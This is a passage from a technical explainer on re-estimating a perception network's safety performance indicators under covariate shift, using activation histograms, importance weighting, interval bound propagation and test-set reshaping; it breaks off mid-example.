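# Re-evaluating a neural network's safety performance on the activations seen in operation

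## How a change of inputs changes a measured safety figure

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the positions of pedestrians. Before engineers use one where its errors could injure people, they measure how often it errs on a test set, a collection of cases with known correct answers. The mix of cases in operation usually differs from the mix in the test set, and this changes the error rate. Re-evaluation means working out the new rate without repeating the whole test. *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou, 2023) proposes doing this with the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs.

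Those numbers come from the network's layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of its pixels), and each later layer takes the list that the previous layer produced. Each neuron in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, often ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. For example, suppose a neuron has two incoming numbers and the weights 3 and −2. For the pair (0.8, 0.2), the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0, so the activation is 2.0. For (0.1, 0.9), the sum is 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.5, so the activation is 0.

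The weights of a deployed network normally stay fixed after training, so the same image always produces the same activations. If the activations over a month of driving differ from those on the test set by more than chance allows, the inputs have changed. Matching activations are weaker evidence that the inputs have stayed the same, since two different images can produce the same activations in the monitored neurons. Cheng and colleagues assume that the neurons they monitor reflect the input distribution well enough.

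### A safety figure is an average

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a target value that a safety argument relies on. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) requires that the quantity be measured and compared with a threshold, and that the comparison bear on a claim in the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The threshold is necessary because a 1% miss rate on one camera means little without knowing how well that camera must perform alongside the vehicle's other sensors. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) adds an exposure, which is the length of time or the number of events over which the target applies.

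If the value of a safety performance indicator (SPI) falls on the wrong side of its threshold, the associated claim is false. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can also be false while its SPI meets the threshold. For perception systems, the basic quantities are the rates of missed objects and ghost objects. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the voting version of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls for at least these two as evidence of acceptable perception.

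Each such rate is an average over a particular mix of cases. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 4% by night, and the test set holds 10,000 labelled pedestrians, 9,000 of them in daylight. The detector misses 45 of the daylight pedestrians and 40 of the 1,000 at night. That makes 85 misses, or 0.85%. Now the vehicles go into service in a place and season where only 40% of the pedestrians they pass are in daylight:

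$$0.4 \times 0.5\% + 0.6 \times 4\% = 2.6\%.$$

The overall miss rate has tripled, although the network's weights have not changed and its miss rates by day and by night are the same as in the test. If a share $q$ of pedestrians appear at night, the SPI is $0.5\% + 3.5\% \times q$. If the target were 1%, the detector would pass on its test set but fail in any service where more than about one pedestrian in seven appears at night.

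The numbers in the example are invented, but the situation is ordinary. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* that detectors often do worse at night because of glare, sensor noise and poor visibility. They also note that EuroCity Persons, a public set of labelled street images, contains considerably more daytime than night-time images. A test set with the same imbalance would overstate the performance of a detector used mostly after dark.

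Darkness does not affect every sensor equally, though. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested a traffic-sign detector that combines a camera with LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance. Darkness does not impair LiDAR because it emits its own light, which the reflective coatings on traffic signs return strongly. Over 221,068 driving sequences, the detector missed 0.49% of the signs that human annotators had marked, and that figure too is an average over the conditions in those sequences. The task and the sensors determine how far, and in which direction, an SPI moves when the mix of conditions changes.

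### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct answer and $p(x,y)$ for how often the two occur together. There are two ways to split this joint frequency:

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) defines three simple kinds of shift by which factor changes while the other stays the same.

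In covariate shift, the input frequencies $p(x)$ change but the probability of each answer given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The day and night example is a covariate shift because dark images become more common, but the season does not affect whether a given image shows a pedestrian. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, attribute covariate shift in perception to changes in weather and lighting and to failing sensors.

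Label shift, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, is a change in the answer frequencies $p(y)$ while the distribution of inputs for each answer, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. In their fault-detection example, a new maintenance policy makes faults rarer, but a faulty machine gives off the same signals as before.

Concept shift changes $p(y \mid x)$ itself. Kouw and Loog describe a prognosis for flu patients in which the outcome "complications" later includes more events. A patient of the same age and severity of illness then has a different chance of falling in that class. No one can detect this change from the patient records, so correcting for concept shift requires labelled cases from the new setting.

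*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) uses a rule of thumb from work on causality to tell covariate shift from label shift. Covariate shift fits tasks that predict an effect from its causes, and label shift fits tasks that predict a cause from its effects, such as predicting a fault from the signal it produces. The rule is harder to apply to images. A pedestrian is part of the cause of the picture, which suggests label shift, but nightfall mostly changes the lighting. The covariate shift assumption is still reasonable for clear photographs because the picture almost determines the answer, so $p(y \mid x)$ is close to 0 or 1 and has little room to change. Several shifts can happen together, and the assumption becomes more fragile when a handful of activations replaces the whole image.

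### The weighting identity

Under covariate shift, labelled test cases already contain what is necessary to compute the operational figure. They merely occur in the wrong proportions. Let $\ell$ be the loss, a number that scores one output of the network $f$ against the correct answer; for a miss rate, $\ell$ is 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 for a detected one. The expected loss in operation is

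$$R_{op} = \sum_y \int \ell(f(x),y)\; p_{op}(y \mid x)\, p_{op}(x)\, dx.$$

Covariate shift allows the replacement of $p_{op}(y \mid x)$ by $p_{test}(y \mid x)$. Multiplying and dividing by $p_{test}(x)$ then gives

$$R_{op} = \sum_y \int \ell(f(x),y)\; \frac{p_{op}(x)}{p_{test}(x)}\; p_{test}(y \mid x)\, p_{test}(x)\, dx = \mathbb{E}_{test}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

The factor $w(x) = p_{op}(x)/p_{test}(x)$ is the density ratio: how much more frequent an input is in operation than in the test set. With $n$ labelled test cases, the estimate of the operational figure is the weighted average

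$$\hat{R}_{op} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

In the example, a day case gets the weight 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and a night case gets 0.6/0.1 = 6. The 45 daytime misses now count as 20 and the 40 night-time misses as 240. The total is 260 in 10,000, or 2.6%, as before. More than nine tenths of this figure comes from the 40 night-time misses, so it is much less certain than the original. Using one weight for all day cases and one for all night cases also assumes that the mix of cases within each is the same in operation as in the test, for example that it rains no more often on operational nights than on test nights.

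The weights have to refer to the same units as the SPI, in this case pedestrians. If 60% of the camera frames in a fleet log come from the night, but a day frame holds three times as many pedestrians on average, only a third of the pedestrians appear at night and the miss rate is about 1.7%. To work with frames instead, one can apply the identity to the number of missed pedestrians per frame and to the number present per frame, then divide the first result by the second.

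The derivation, which *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) calls "a classic trick", does not depend on the kind of network or the kind of error. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) used it to prove that weighted cross-validation, a way of estimating a model's error from its training data, stays almost unbiased under covariate shift. The proof covers any loss, including a simple count of errors, and any model, including multi-layer networks. They also simulated a small regression problem with 150 training points 1,000 times, choosing among settings of a model by its estimated error. The mean test error was 0.077 when they chose by the weighted estimate and 0.356 when they chose by the unweighted one, compared with 0.069 when they chose by the true test error.

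The result requires covariate shift. It also requires the support of the test distribution, meaning the region of inputs it can produce, to contain the support of the operational distribution, a condition that *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) states explicitly. Otherwise the derivation divides by zero. Suppose that 5% of operational pedestrians appear in fog, that the test set has no fog, and that the remaining 95% follow the 40/60 mix. Those 95% contribute 0.95 × 2.6%, or 2.47 percentage points, to the miss rate. The fog cases contribute between 0 and 5 points, so the true miss rate is between 2.47% and 7.47%, and no choice of weights can narrow that range.

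The proof by Sugiyama and colleagues also assumes that the density ratio is known, but an engineer has to estimate it. In their regression problem, where the input was a single number, estimating the densities from data increased the error only slightly. A camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, too many to estimate their joint density directly, which is a good reason to compare the activations of a few neurons instead.

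### Labels, retraining and unusual inputs

Cheng and colleagues assume that the miss rate usually cannot be measured again on operational images during operation, because someone would have to collect the data, within technical and societal limits, and then label it. Missed pedestrians add to the difficulty because they leave no entry in the detector's own log, so only a person or another sensor can find them. In other fields the correct answer arrives by itself, but late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of fraud, which may come to light only after an investigation or a chargeback, and loan default, which happens months after the lending decision.

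Retraining the network on the new mix is a second option. Cheng and colleagues call it "problematic" for safety-related components without explaining why. One reason is that retraining changes the weights, so the old test results no longer describe the network in the vehicle. Ratiu and colleagues cite a clause of UL 4600 that requires manufacturers to mitigate the risks of software updates, with an impact analysis that covers the SPIs. Preparing new training data also takes time. George and colleagues generated artificial night images from labelled day images to reduce labelling, but one of their two detectors still needed real labelled night images, equal in number to 20% of the synthetic set, before it matched a detector trained on the full real night-time set. Ratiu and colleagues list measures an operator can take in the meantime, from lowering speeds or shrinking the operating area to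 grounding the fleet. Choosing among them requires a current estimate of the miss rate.

A third idea is to watch for unusual inputs. Out-of-distribution detectors are programs that check inputs one at a time and flag any that are unlike the training data. They are useful against surprises such as an animal that the network has no category for, but they don't show whether a change in the mix of familiar inputs has changed the safety figure. In the day and night example, the test set contains a thousand night-time pedestrians, the training data presumably contains many more, and no single image in operation need be unusual. A detector could flag nothing all winter while the miss rate rose from 0.85% to 2.6%. Cheng and colleagues note that, in general, the SPI may differ even if every operational input is within the distribution.

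The apparent size of an input change can be a poor guide to its effect on performance. In *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, Ginsberg (2023) blacked out the corners of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Despite this visible change, a simple network stayed near 100% accuracy, probably because the digits sit in the middle. In a second case, the AUC of a heart disease classifier fell from 0.85 on patients from Cleveland and Hungary to 0.42 on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, although the distributions of the nine input variables looked similar. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.42 is worse than chance. Ginsberg treats this case as covariate shift, but the partly reversed ranking suggests that the link between the variables and the disease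 may also have differed between the hospitals. In that case, weighting would not have repaired the estimate. Leest and colleagues report a similar mismatch in production systems, where a failed data transfer that empties a whole group of columns may do little harm, while a short delay in one variable may do a lot.

### What each method needs

The main re-evaluation methods combine up to three kinds of information in different ways. Labelled test cases exist for almost any safety-related network, since the original SPI was calculated from them. A summary of operational activations, such as a histogram for each neuron, takes little storage, and the vehicle can send it without sending any images. Raw operational inputs contain the most information but are the hardest to get.

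| Method | Labelled test cases | Summary of operational activations | Raw operational inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing test cases until activations match | yes | yes | no |
| Weighting test cases | yes | enough for weights based on the summary | yes, if an algorithm learns the weights from individual cases |
| Labelling a few operational cases | helpful | helpful for choosing the cases | yes, for the cases to label |
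| Estimating error from the network's outputs | yes, for calibration | no | yes, or the stored outputs for them |

The first row is the proposal of Cheng and colleagues. The last row matches the usual setup in research on performance estimation, which *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes as a labelled source dataset, an unlabelled set from the new setting and the trained model. Every method also needs the exact version of the network that is in service, because activations and outputs from another version are not comparable. Before any shift occurs, an operator has to choose what to store. Stored histograms are enough for the first method, but nobody can later label images that the vehicles have discarded.

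## Recording neuron activations during operation

Cheng and colleagues propose to keep neither the camera images nor the individual activations. They count how often the activation of each chosen neuron falls in each of a fixed set of intervals, called bins. Before deployment, an engineer chooses a layer, some neurons in it, a starting value $c$, a bin width $\Delta$ and a highest bin number $N$. The bin number of an activation $x$ is then

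$$b(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \le x \le c+\Delta,\\ j & \text{if } c+j\Delta < x \le c+(j+1)\Delta, \quad j = 1,\dots,N.\end{cases}$$

With $c = 0$ and $\Delta = 3$, an activation of 2.0 goes into bin 0 and an activation of 7.4 into bin 2. Each time the network processes an input, the recording program adds one to the count for the bin that each monitored neuron's activation falls in, then discards the activations and the input. Dividing a neuron's counts by the number of inputs gives its activation histogram, where $h_i^{op}(j)$ is the share of operational inputs that put neuron $i$ in bin $j$. Running the test set through the same network with the same bins gives $h_i^{test}(j)$, and neither histogram requires labels.

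### Choosing the neurons

In their experiment on handwritten digits, Cheng and colleagues monitored 20 neurons in layers close to the network's output. Neurons there generally respond to high-level features, such as part of a shape, rather than to the brightness of single pixels. To choose which neurons to monitor, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, calculate how strongly a small change in each neuron's activation would change the output for a class, and keep the neurons with the largest effect. If the monitored layer feeds straight into an output layer with no activation function, this effect is the weight connecting the monitored neuron to the output neuron for that class.

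That ranking favours neurons that most affect the predicted class, but a safety figure may also depend on conditions such as lighting. Training pushes a pedestrian detector to give the same answer by day and by night, so neurons near its output may respond almost equally to both. Their histograms would then barely change as nights grew longer and the miss rate rose. An engineer can check for this before deployment by splitting the labelled test set into day and night cases and comparing their histograms.

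Most camera networks also contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image and produce a map of activations for each filter. Recording every position would take many counters, and the counts would change whenever an object moved sideways. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reduces each map to its minimum, its maximum and the share of positions with a positive value. The paper uses these three numbers to detect unusual images, but a histogram could record them equally well.

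The recording program counts camera frames, so the conversion from frames to pedestrians is still necessary. The program cannot count pedestrians directly because it would leave out the ones the detector missed.

### A guaranteed range for each neuron

Every activation has to fall in some bin, including activations that no test case has produced. Cheng and colleagues guarantee this with interval bound propagation, a calculation that carries a lower and an upper limit through the network in place of a single input. It starts from the limits of the input, which exist because, for example, pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum. For a neuron with weights $w_k$ whose incoming numbers lie between $l_k$ and $u_k$, the largest possible sum is

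$$\sum_{w_k>0} w_k u_k + \sum_{w_k<0} w_k l_k,$$

and exchanging $u_k$ and $l_k$ gives the smallest. The neuron with weights 3 and −2 from the earlier example, with both inputs between −1 and 1, has a sum between −5 and 5. ReLU turns this into an activation between 0 and 5, and the next layer takes that interval as its input. The step works for any activation function that never decreases, since the ends of the interval then stay the ends. A feed-forward network contains no loops, so one pass is enough, and Cheng and colleagues put the running time as proportional to the number of neurons.

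The starting value and the highest bin number follow from the limits $v_{i,min}$ and $v_{i,max}$ of the monitored neurons:

$$c = \min_i v_{i,min}, \qquad N = \left\lceil \frac{\max_i v_{i,max} - c}{\Delta} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the paper's example, a small network takes three inputs between −1 and 1 and has two ReLU neurons in the monitored layer. Propagation gives both a lower limit of 0, and upper limits of 14 and 5. With a bin width of 3, $c = 0$ and $N = \lceil 14/3 \rceil = 5$. The definition then provides six bins, from 0 to 5, though the last one covers values from 15 to 18 and always stays empty. The neuron with the upper limit of 5 only ever uses bins 0 and 1, which is a coarse record of its behaviour. Cheng and colleagues use the same bins for all neurons to keep the notation simple and say that this is easy to relax.

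The engineer has to choose the histogram bins before operation because the vehicle keeps only the counts and discards the activations, which therefore can't be sorted into new bins later. The engineer can still re-bin the test activations at any time by running the test set again. Histograms from different vehicles or months can be added together only if they use the same bins.

The guaranteed range may be far wider than the values that occur, because it covers every combination of pixel values, including random patterns that no camera would produce, and because the calculation treats a neuron's inputs as if they could vary independently. For example, suppose an input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, one neuron outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive, and another outputs $-x$ when $x$ is negative. At most one of them is active at a time, so a third neuron that adds the two never exceeds 1, but interval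 bound propagation gives it an upper limit of 2. Such overestimates can multiply from layer to layer. If a neuron has a guaranteed range of 0 to 500 but stays below 8 on the whole test set, dividing the range into 16 equal bins would put every test case in bin 0. The bin width should therefore be based on the spread of the test activations, and the unused bins take up only a little memory.

The outermost bins can instead be left open-ended. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) divides a neuron's values into four intervals, the lowest and highest of which have no outer limit. *RangeAD* (2026) derives its interval borders from 1% or 0.1% quantiles, the values that cut off that share of the observed activations. Open-ended bins need no guaranteed range, but they do not record how far an activation went beyond the familiar values.

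### Two measures of similarity

Suppose that each image shows one pedestrian, and that one monitored neuron responds to dark scenes. By day, 80% of the images put it in bin 0 and 20% in bin 1. At night, 10% put it in bin 0, 30% in bin 1 and 60% in bin 2. The mixes from the earlier example, and a service that runs only by day, then produce these histograms:

| | Bin 0 | Bin 1 | Bin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
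| Test set, 10% at night | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Operation, 60% at night | 38% | 26% | 36% |
| Operation, day only | 80% | 20% | 0% |

One of the two measures that Cheng and colleagues define uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The test set and the operational data are κ-KL similar if every monitored neuron $i$ satisfies

$$\sum_{j=0}^{N} h_i^{test}(j)\,\ln\frac{h_i^{test}(j)}{h_i^{op}(j)} \le \kappa.$$

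The sum is 0 for identical histograms. For the test set and the service with 60% of its pedestrians at night, it is 0.73 ln(0.73/0.38) + 0.21 ln(0.21/0.26) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.36), or about 0.32.

The other measure, ε-portion similarity, limits the difference in each bin. Every neuron $i$ and every bin $j$ must satisfy

$$-\epsilon \le h_i^{op}(j) - h_i^{test}(j) \le \epsilon.$$

The largest difference in the example is 35 percentage points, in bin 0, so the two histograms are similar only if ε is at least 0.35. Cheng and colleagues set ε to 0.01 in their experiment.

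The measures treat empty bins very differently. In the service that runs only by day, no operational images fall in bin 2, but 6% of the test cases do. The KL sum then divides by zero, and Cheng and colleagues suggest returning "undefined" or infinity. Yet the network is safer in this service than on the test set, with a miss rate of 0.5% instead of 0.85%. The reverse case is more worrying, because the KL sum can stay small when operational images fall in a bin with no test cases. Suppose 5% of operational images show fog and fall in such a bin, while the rest follow the test mix. By the usual convention that 0 × ln 0 is 0, that bin adds nothing to the KL sum, which is only ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. By contrast, the ε-portion measure gives a difference of 7 points for the day-only service and 5 points for the fog.

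ε-portion similarity tolerates empty bins and leads to the linear constraints that the later optimisation needs. Its weakness is that the tolerance is absolute. With ε = 0.01, a bin may grow from 0.1% of inputs to 1.1%, an elevenfold increase. Such growth raises the risk considerably if a rare kind of scene causes most of the misses.

### Sampling noise and the width of the bins

According to Cheng and colleagues, neither measure is sensitive to the number of operational inputs, because both compare shares and not counts. That is true of the formulas, but the shares themselves fluctuate. If a bin's true share is $p$, then the share among $n$ independent inputs has a standard deviation of

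$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Their experiment used 5,300 operational images. For a bin that holds 20% of the inputs, the measured share has a standard deviation of about 0.55 percentage points, so it would miss the true value by more than one point about 7% of the time. For a bin that holds half the inputs, this happens about 15% of the time. With 20 neurons, at least one bin is likely to exceed the limit of ε = 0.01 by chance alone. Sampling noise in the test set makes this even more likely. Reducing the standard deviation to a quarter of ε for a bin that holds half the inputs takes 40,000 independent inputs. A camera with 30 frames per second produces that many frames in about 22 minutes, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they provide far fewer independent inputs.

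κ-KL similarity is infinite if a bin receives no recorded inputs but contains even one case from the test set. This can happen by chance, since a bin with a true share of 0.02% has about a one in three chance of receiving none of 5,300 inputs.

Wider bins hold more inputs and are less often empty, but they can hide a real change. In the paper's small example, a neuron could move from around 0.5 to around 2.5 without leaving bin 0. Narrower bins would show this move, but they can also make the ε-portion measure far too lenient. Suppose a neuron has 100 bins that each hold 1% of the test cases, and in operation the first 50 bins fall to 0.1% each while the other 50 rise to 1.9%. Each bin has changed by only 0.9 percentage points, so the histograms are similar at ε = 0.01, even though the share of inputs in the first 50 bins has dropped from 50% to 5%. An engineer should therefore choose ε and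 the bin width together, for instance by checking whether the measure separates test sets with deliberately different mixes of inputs.

### Monitors that raise an alarm for single inputs

Other monitors store which activation values are familiar but not how often they occur. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka record only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off. For each class, they collect the on/off patterns of all the training images that the network classified correctly. They then add every pattern that differs from a collected one in at most γ neurons (a Hamming distance of at most γ), where γ is chosen in advance. With γ = 1, for example, they also add 101, 011 and 000 for a collected pattern 001. The monitor stores each class's set as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes/no decisions, and raises an alarm when an input's pattern is not in the set for the predicted class.

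On MNIST digits, the network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. With γ = 0, a monitor covering 40 neurons raised an alarm on 7.66% of the validation images, and the network had misclassified 10.70% of those. With γ = 2, alarms fell to 0.6% of images, and the misclassified share of flagged images rose to 31.66%. On German traffic signs, with a monitor for the stop sign only, raising γ from 0 to 3 reduced alarms from 32.92% to 4.58% and increased the misclassified share from 10.13% to 54.54%.

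Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, store the minimum and maximum activation of each neuron. These ranges form a box in the space of activations. A single box around a whole class would contain much empty space, so they first divide the class's training images into clusters and build a box for each. The monitor accepts an input if it lies in any box of the predicted class. Storing a box takes two numbers per neuron, however large the training set is. To test the monitor, they trained networks on some of the classes in four image collections and then tested them on all the classes. For an MNIST network trained on five of the ten digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms. Checking the 10,000 MNIST test images took 2 seconds with boxes in four layers and 17 seconds with on/off patterns in one layer. The on/off method ran out of memory (8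 GB) on a layer of 84 neurons.

Later versions refine the boxes. Cheng applies interval bound propagation to a small neighbourhood of each training image and widens the stored ranges accordingly, so that tiny changes in lighting no longer cause alarms. This cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% on a laboratory race track, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, also build boxes from misclassified inputs and return "uncertain" when an input falls in both kinds of box.

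Yahiaoui and colleagues replace the yes/no answer with a score, the number of monitored values outside the nearest box. In their tests, adding earlier layers helped to reveal a change in the general look of the images but not a change in what they showed. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they measured the chance that the score ranks an image from a very different collection above a familiar one. Adding the last four convolutional layers to the second-to-last layer raised this chance from 92.5% to 95.5%. For the 100-class version, CIFAR-100, and images from similar collections, the same addition lowered it from 79.6% to 76.2%.

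### Methods that compare whole batches

*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a batch of operational inputs comes from the same distribution as a reference batch. It represents each input by an activation graph, which contains the weight of every connection between two layers multiplied by the activation entering that connection. The method first stores each class's average graph, computed from 1,000 training images. It then measures the distance from a new input's graph to each average, which gives ten numbers for a ten-class problem. For each of the ten numbers, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two batches' cumulative distributions and calculates how probable such a gap would be if both batches came from the same distribution. The method reports a shift if any of the ten probabilities is below 0.05/10, where dividing by ten keeps the rate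 of false reports under 5%.

Arnal and colleagues added noise, blur or geometric distortion to images from standard collections and compared their method with the same tests applied to the network's output confidences. Averaged over all settings, their method detected the shift in 40.7% of batches of 100 inputs, and the comparison method in 24.7%. With batches of 1,000, the figures were 80.4% and 59.2%. These averages depend on how severe the distortions were, so only the comparison between the methods applies to other cases. The gap was widest for blur. When half of the MNIST images were strongly blurred, their method detected the shift in 92.4% of batches of 100, and the comparison method in 5.3%. Their method had no advantage under label shift. It worked better on a layer further from the output, which raised the average detection rate from 51.9% to 56.4% on MNIST and from 44.9% to 53.7%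 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. A monitor built only on the last layers may therefore be slow to reveal a covariate shift.

*SafeML* compares distributions of the input variables themselves. During training, it stores the distribution of each variable for each class. In operation, it collects a buffer of inputs, measures their statistical distance from the stored distributions, and uses that distance to estimate accuracy. If the distance is large, the system switches to another method or calls a human.

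The experiments in *SafeML* include XOR, a small artificial problem with two variables and two classes that no straight line can separate. A linear classifier reached an accuracy of 0.51 in the worst of ten trials and 0.59 on average. The accuracy estimate based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.77, and another distance gave 0.99. For a decision tree with a worst accuracy of 0.987, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate was 0.928. The estimates thus overstated accuracy most for the classifier that performed worst. *SafeML* also notes the opposite limitation, that a distance overstates the problem when an algorithm tolerates a change in its inputs.

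| Method | Stored before operation | Collected in operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation histograms | bin limits and test histograms | counts per neuron and bin | comparison of batches, later a new safety figure |
| On/off patterns | familiar patterns for each class | nothing beyond the current input | alarm for each input |
| Minimum and maximum boxes | two limits per neuron and box | nothing beyond the current input | alarm or score for each input |
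| Activation graphs | average graph of each class | distances to the averages for each input | decision whether a batch has shifted |
| Distributions of input variables | distribution for each class | a buffer of inputs | distance and estimated accuracy |

### Alarm rates, distances and the miss rate

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka suggest that developers treat frequent unseen patterns as a sign that the inputs have shifted and the network may need an update. The share of inputs that raise an alarm cannot replace an error rate, however. In their MNIST results at γ = 2, the network makes 119 errors in 10,000 images and the monitor raises 60 alarms. Only 19 of those alarms mark errors, so 100 errors raise no alarm. Multiplying a new alarm rate by the old share of errors among alarms doesn't give a reliable error rate either. They note that this share carries over to operation only if the inputs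 have not shifted, and in that case no re-evaluation is needed.

A distance between histograms measures how much the activations in operation differ from those in the test set, but not whether the difference makes the network safer or more dangerous. Suppose the test set contained equal numbers of day and night pedestrians, one neuron separated the two perfectly, and the miss rate was 2.25%. The miss rate would fall to 1.2% in a service with 80% of its pedestrians by day, and rise to 3.3% in a service with 80% at night. Both services would be the same distance from the test set, with a KL sum of 0.22 and a difference of 30 percentage points in each bin, so no threshold on the distance could accept the safer service and reject the more dangerous one.

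An operator may still set a limit on an alarm rate or a distance to support a claim that the inputs remain similar to those in the test. But neither quantity is an SPI for missed pedestrians, because neither contains any of the information in the labelled test set about which cases the network gets wrong.

### Storage, privacy and what histograms discard

Histograms for 20 neurons, with 16 bins each and four bytes per count, take 1,280 bytes, whether they cover an hour or a year. Uncompressed one-megapixel colour images at 30 frames per second would take about 324 gigabytes per hour. The raw activations of the 20 neurons, at four bytes each per frame, would take less than 9 megabytes per hour, so storage alone is not a strong reason to prefer histograms to raw activations.

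Privacy is a better reason to store histograms instead of individual activations. Cheng and colleagues point out that the device running the network can compute the histograms, so no image has to leave it. A stored row of activations comes from one moment and may reveal something about the scene, while a histogram over thousands of frames combines many scenes. The protection is weaker when there is less data, and a histogram from one short trip could show that a certain vehicle was driving at night. Cheng and colleagues offer no formal privacy guarantee, so an operator who needs one would have to add it, for example by combining the counts from many vehicles before anyone sees them.

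Keeping only a histogram for each neuron loses the record of which activations occurred together, which can make a re-estimated figure wrong. It also loses the order of events, so a thousand foggy frames look the same whether they came from one morning or from a hundred short patches of fog. Separate histograms for each day, region and version of the network recover some of this information with almost no overhead. The operator can combine daily counts into a monthly total at any time, but cannot recover them from that total.

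## Removing test cases until the activations match

Cheng and colleagues remove test cases until the rest produce nearly the same activation histograms as the operational inputs, then use the labels of the remaining cases to recompute the SPI. Each removal discards a labelled case, so they look for the smallest set of removals that brings every bin of every monitored neuron within ε of its operational share.

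### One neuron

Suppose a test set has 100 cases and the engineer monitors one neuron, dividing its activations into two bins. The network fails on 1 of the 80 cases in bin A and 5 of the 20 in bin B, so the measured failure rate is 6%. In operation, half of the inputs fall in each bin. With ε = 0.02, bin A may hold between 48% and 52% of the remaining test cases.

The engineer removes cases from bin A one at a time. After 58 removals, bin A holds 22 of the 42 remaining cases, or 52.4%, which is slightly too many. The next removal leaves 21 of 41, or 51.2%, and the histograms match. At least 59 removals are needed, because removing a case from bin B instead would raise bin A's share. Cheng and colleagues point out that a greedy algorithm, which takes the best next step each time and never reverses one, is enough when only one neuron has to match.

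The new failure rate depends on whether bin A's only failure is among the 59 removed cases:

| Test set | Bin A | Bin B | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 cases, 1 failure | 20 cases, 5 failures | 6.0% |
| Reshaped, A's failure removed | 21 cases, 0 failures | 20 cases, 5 failures | 12.2% |
| Reshaped, A's failure kept | 21 cases, 1 failure | 20 cases, 5 failures | 14.6% |

If each bin's failure rate is the same in operation as in the test, the operational rate is 0.5 × 1.25% + 0.5 × 25%, or 13.1%. Both reshaped figures are far closer to this than the original 6%.

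Removing as few cases as possible biases the new figure towards the old one, because the removals stop as soon as the histogram enters the permitted range, on the side nearest the original mix. The effect is small here, where the reshaped rate averages 12.8% over all the ways of choosing the 59 cases. With ε = 0.1, however, 50 removals are enough, which leaves 30 cases in bin A and a failure rate of 10% or 12%, both too low. When operation is more dangerous than the test, a large ε makes the re-estimated figure too optimistic.

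Removing cases also makes the estimate less precise. A standard 95% confidence interval for 5 failures in 41 cases runs from about 4% to 26%, so in this small example chance matters far more than whether one failure in bin A is kept or removed. The problem is smaller with larger test sets. In the earlier example with 9,000 pedestrians by day and 1,000 at night, suppose that one neuron separated day from night perfectly, and that 60% of operational pedestrians appeared at night. With ε = 0.01, the engineer would have to remove 8,306 of the 10,000 cases, all from the day. The remaining 1,694 would give a miss rate of about 2.6%, which is correct, and would still include all 40 night-time misses.

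### Several neurons

Each test case falls in one bin of every monitored neuron's histogram, so removing a case changes all the histograms. Cheng and colleagues give the example of an image that falls in an overfull bin for one neuron but in a bin that should keep its cases for another. Removing the image would reduce both bins. It would also shrink the test set, which would slightly raise the share of every bin that did not contain the image.

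For example, suppose that 100 test cases fall into the bins of two neurons as follows:

| | Neuron 2, bin 0 | Neuron 2, bin 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, bin 0 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Neuron 1, bin 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

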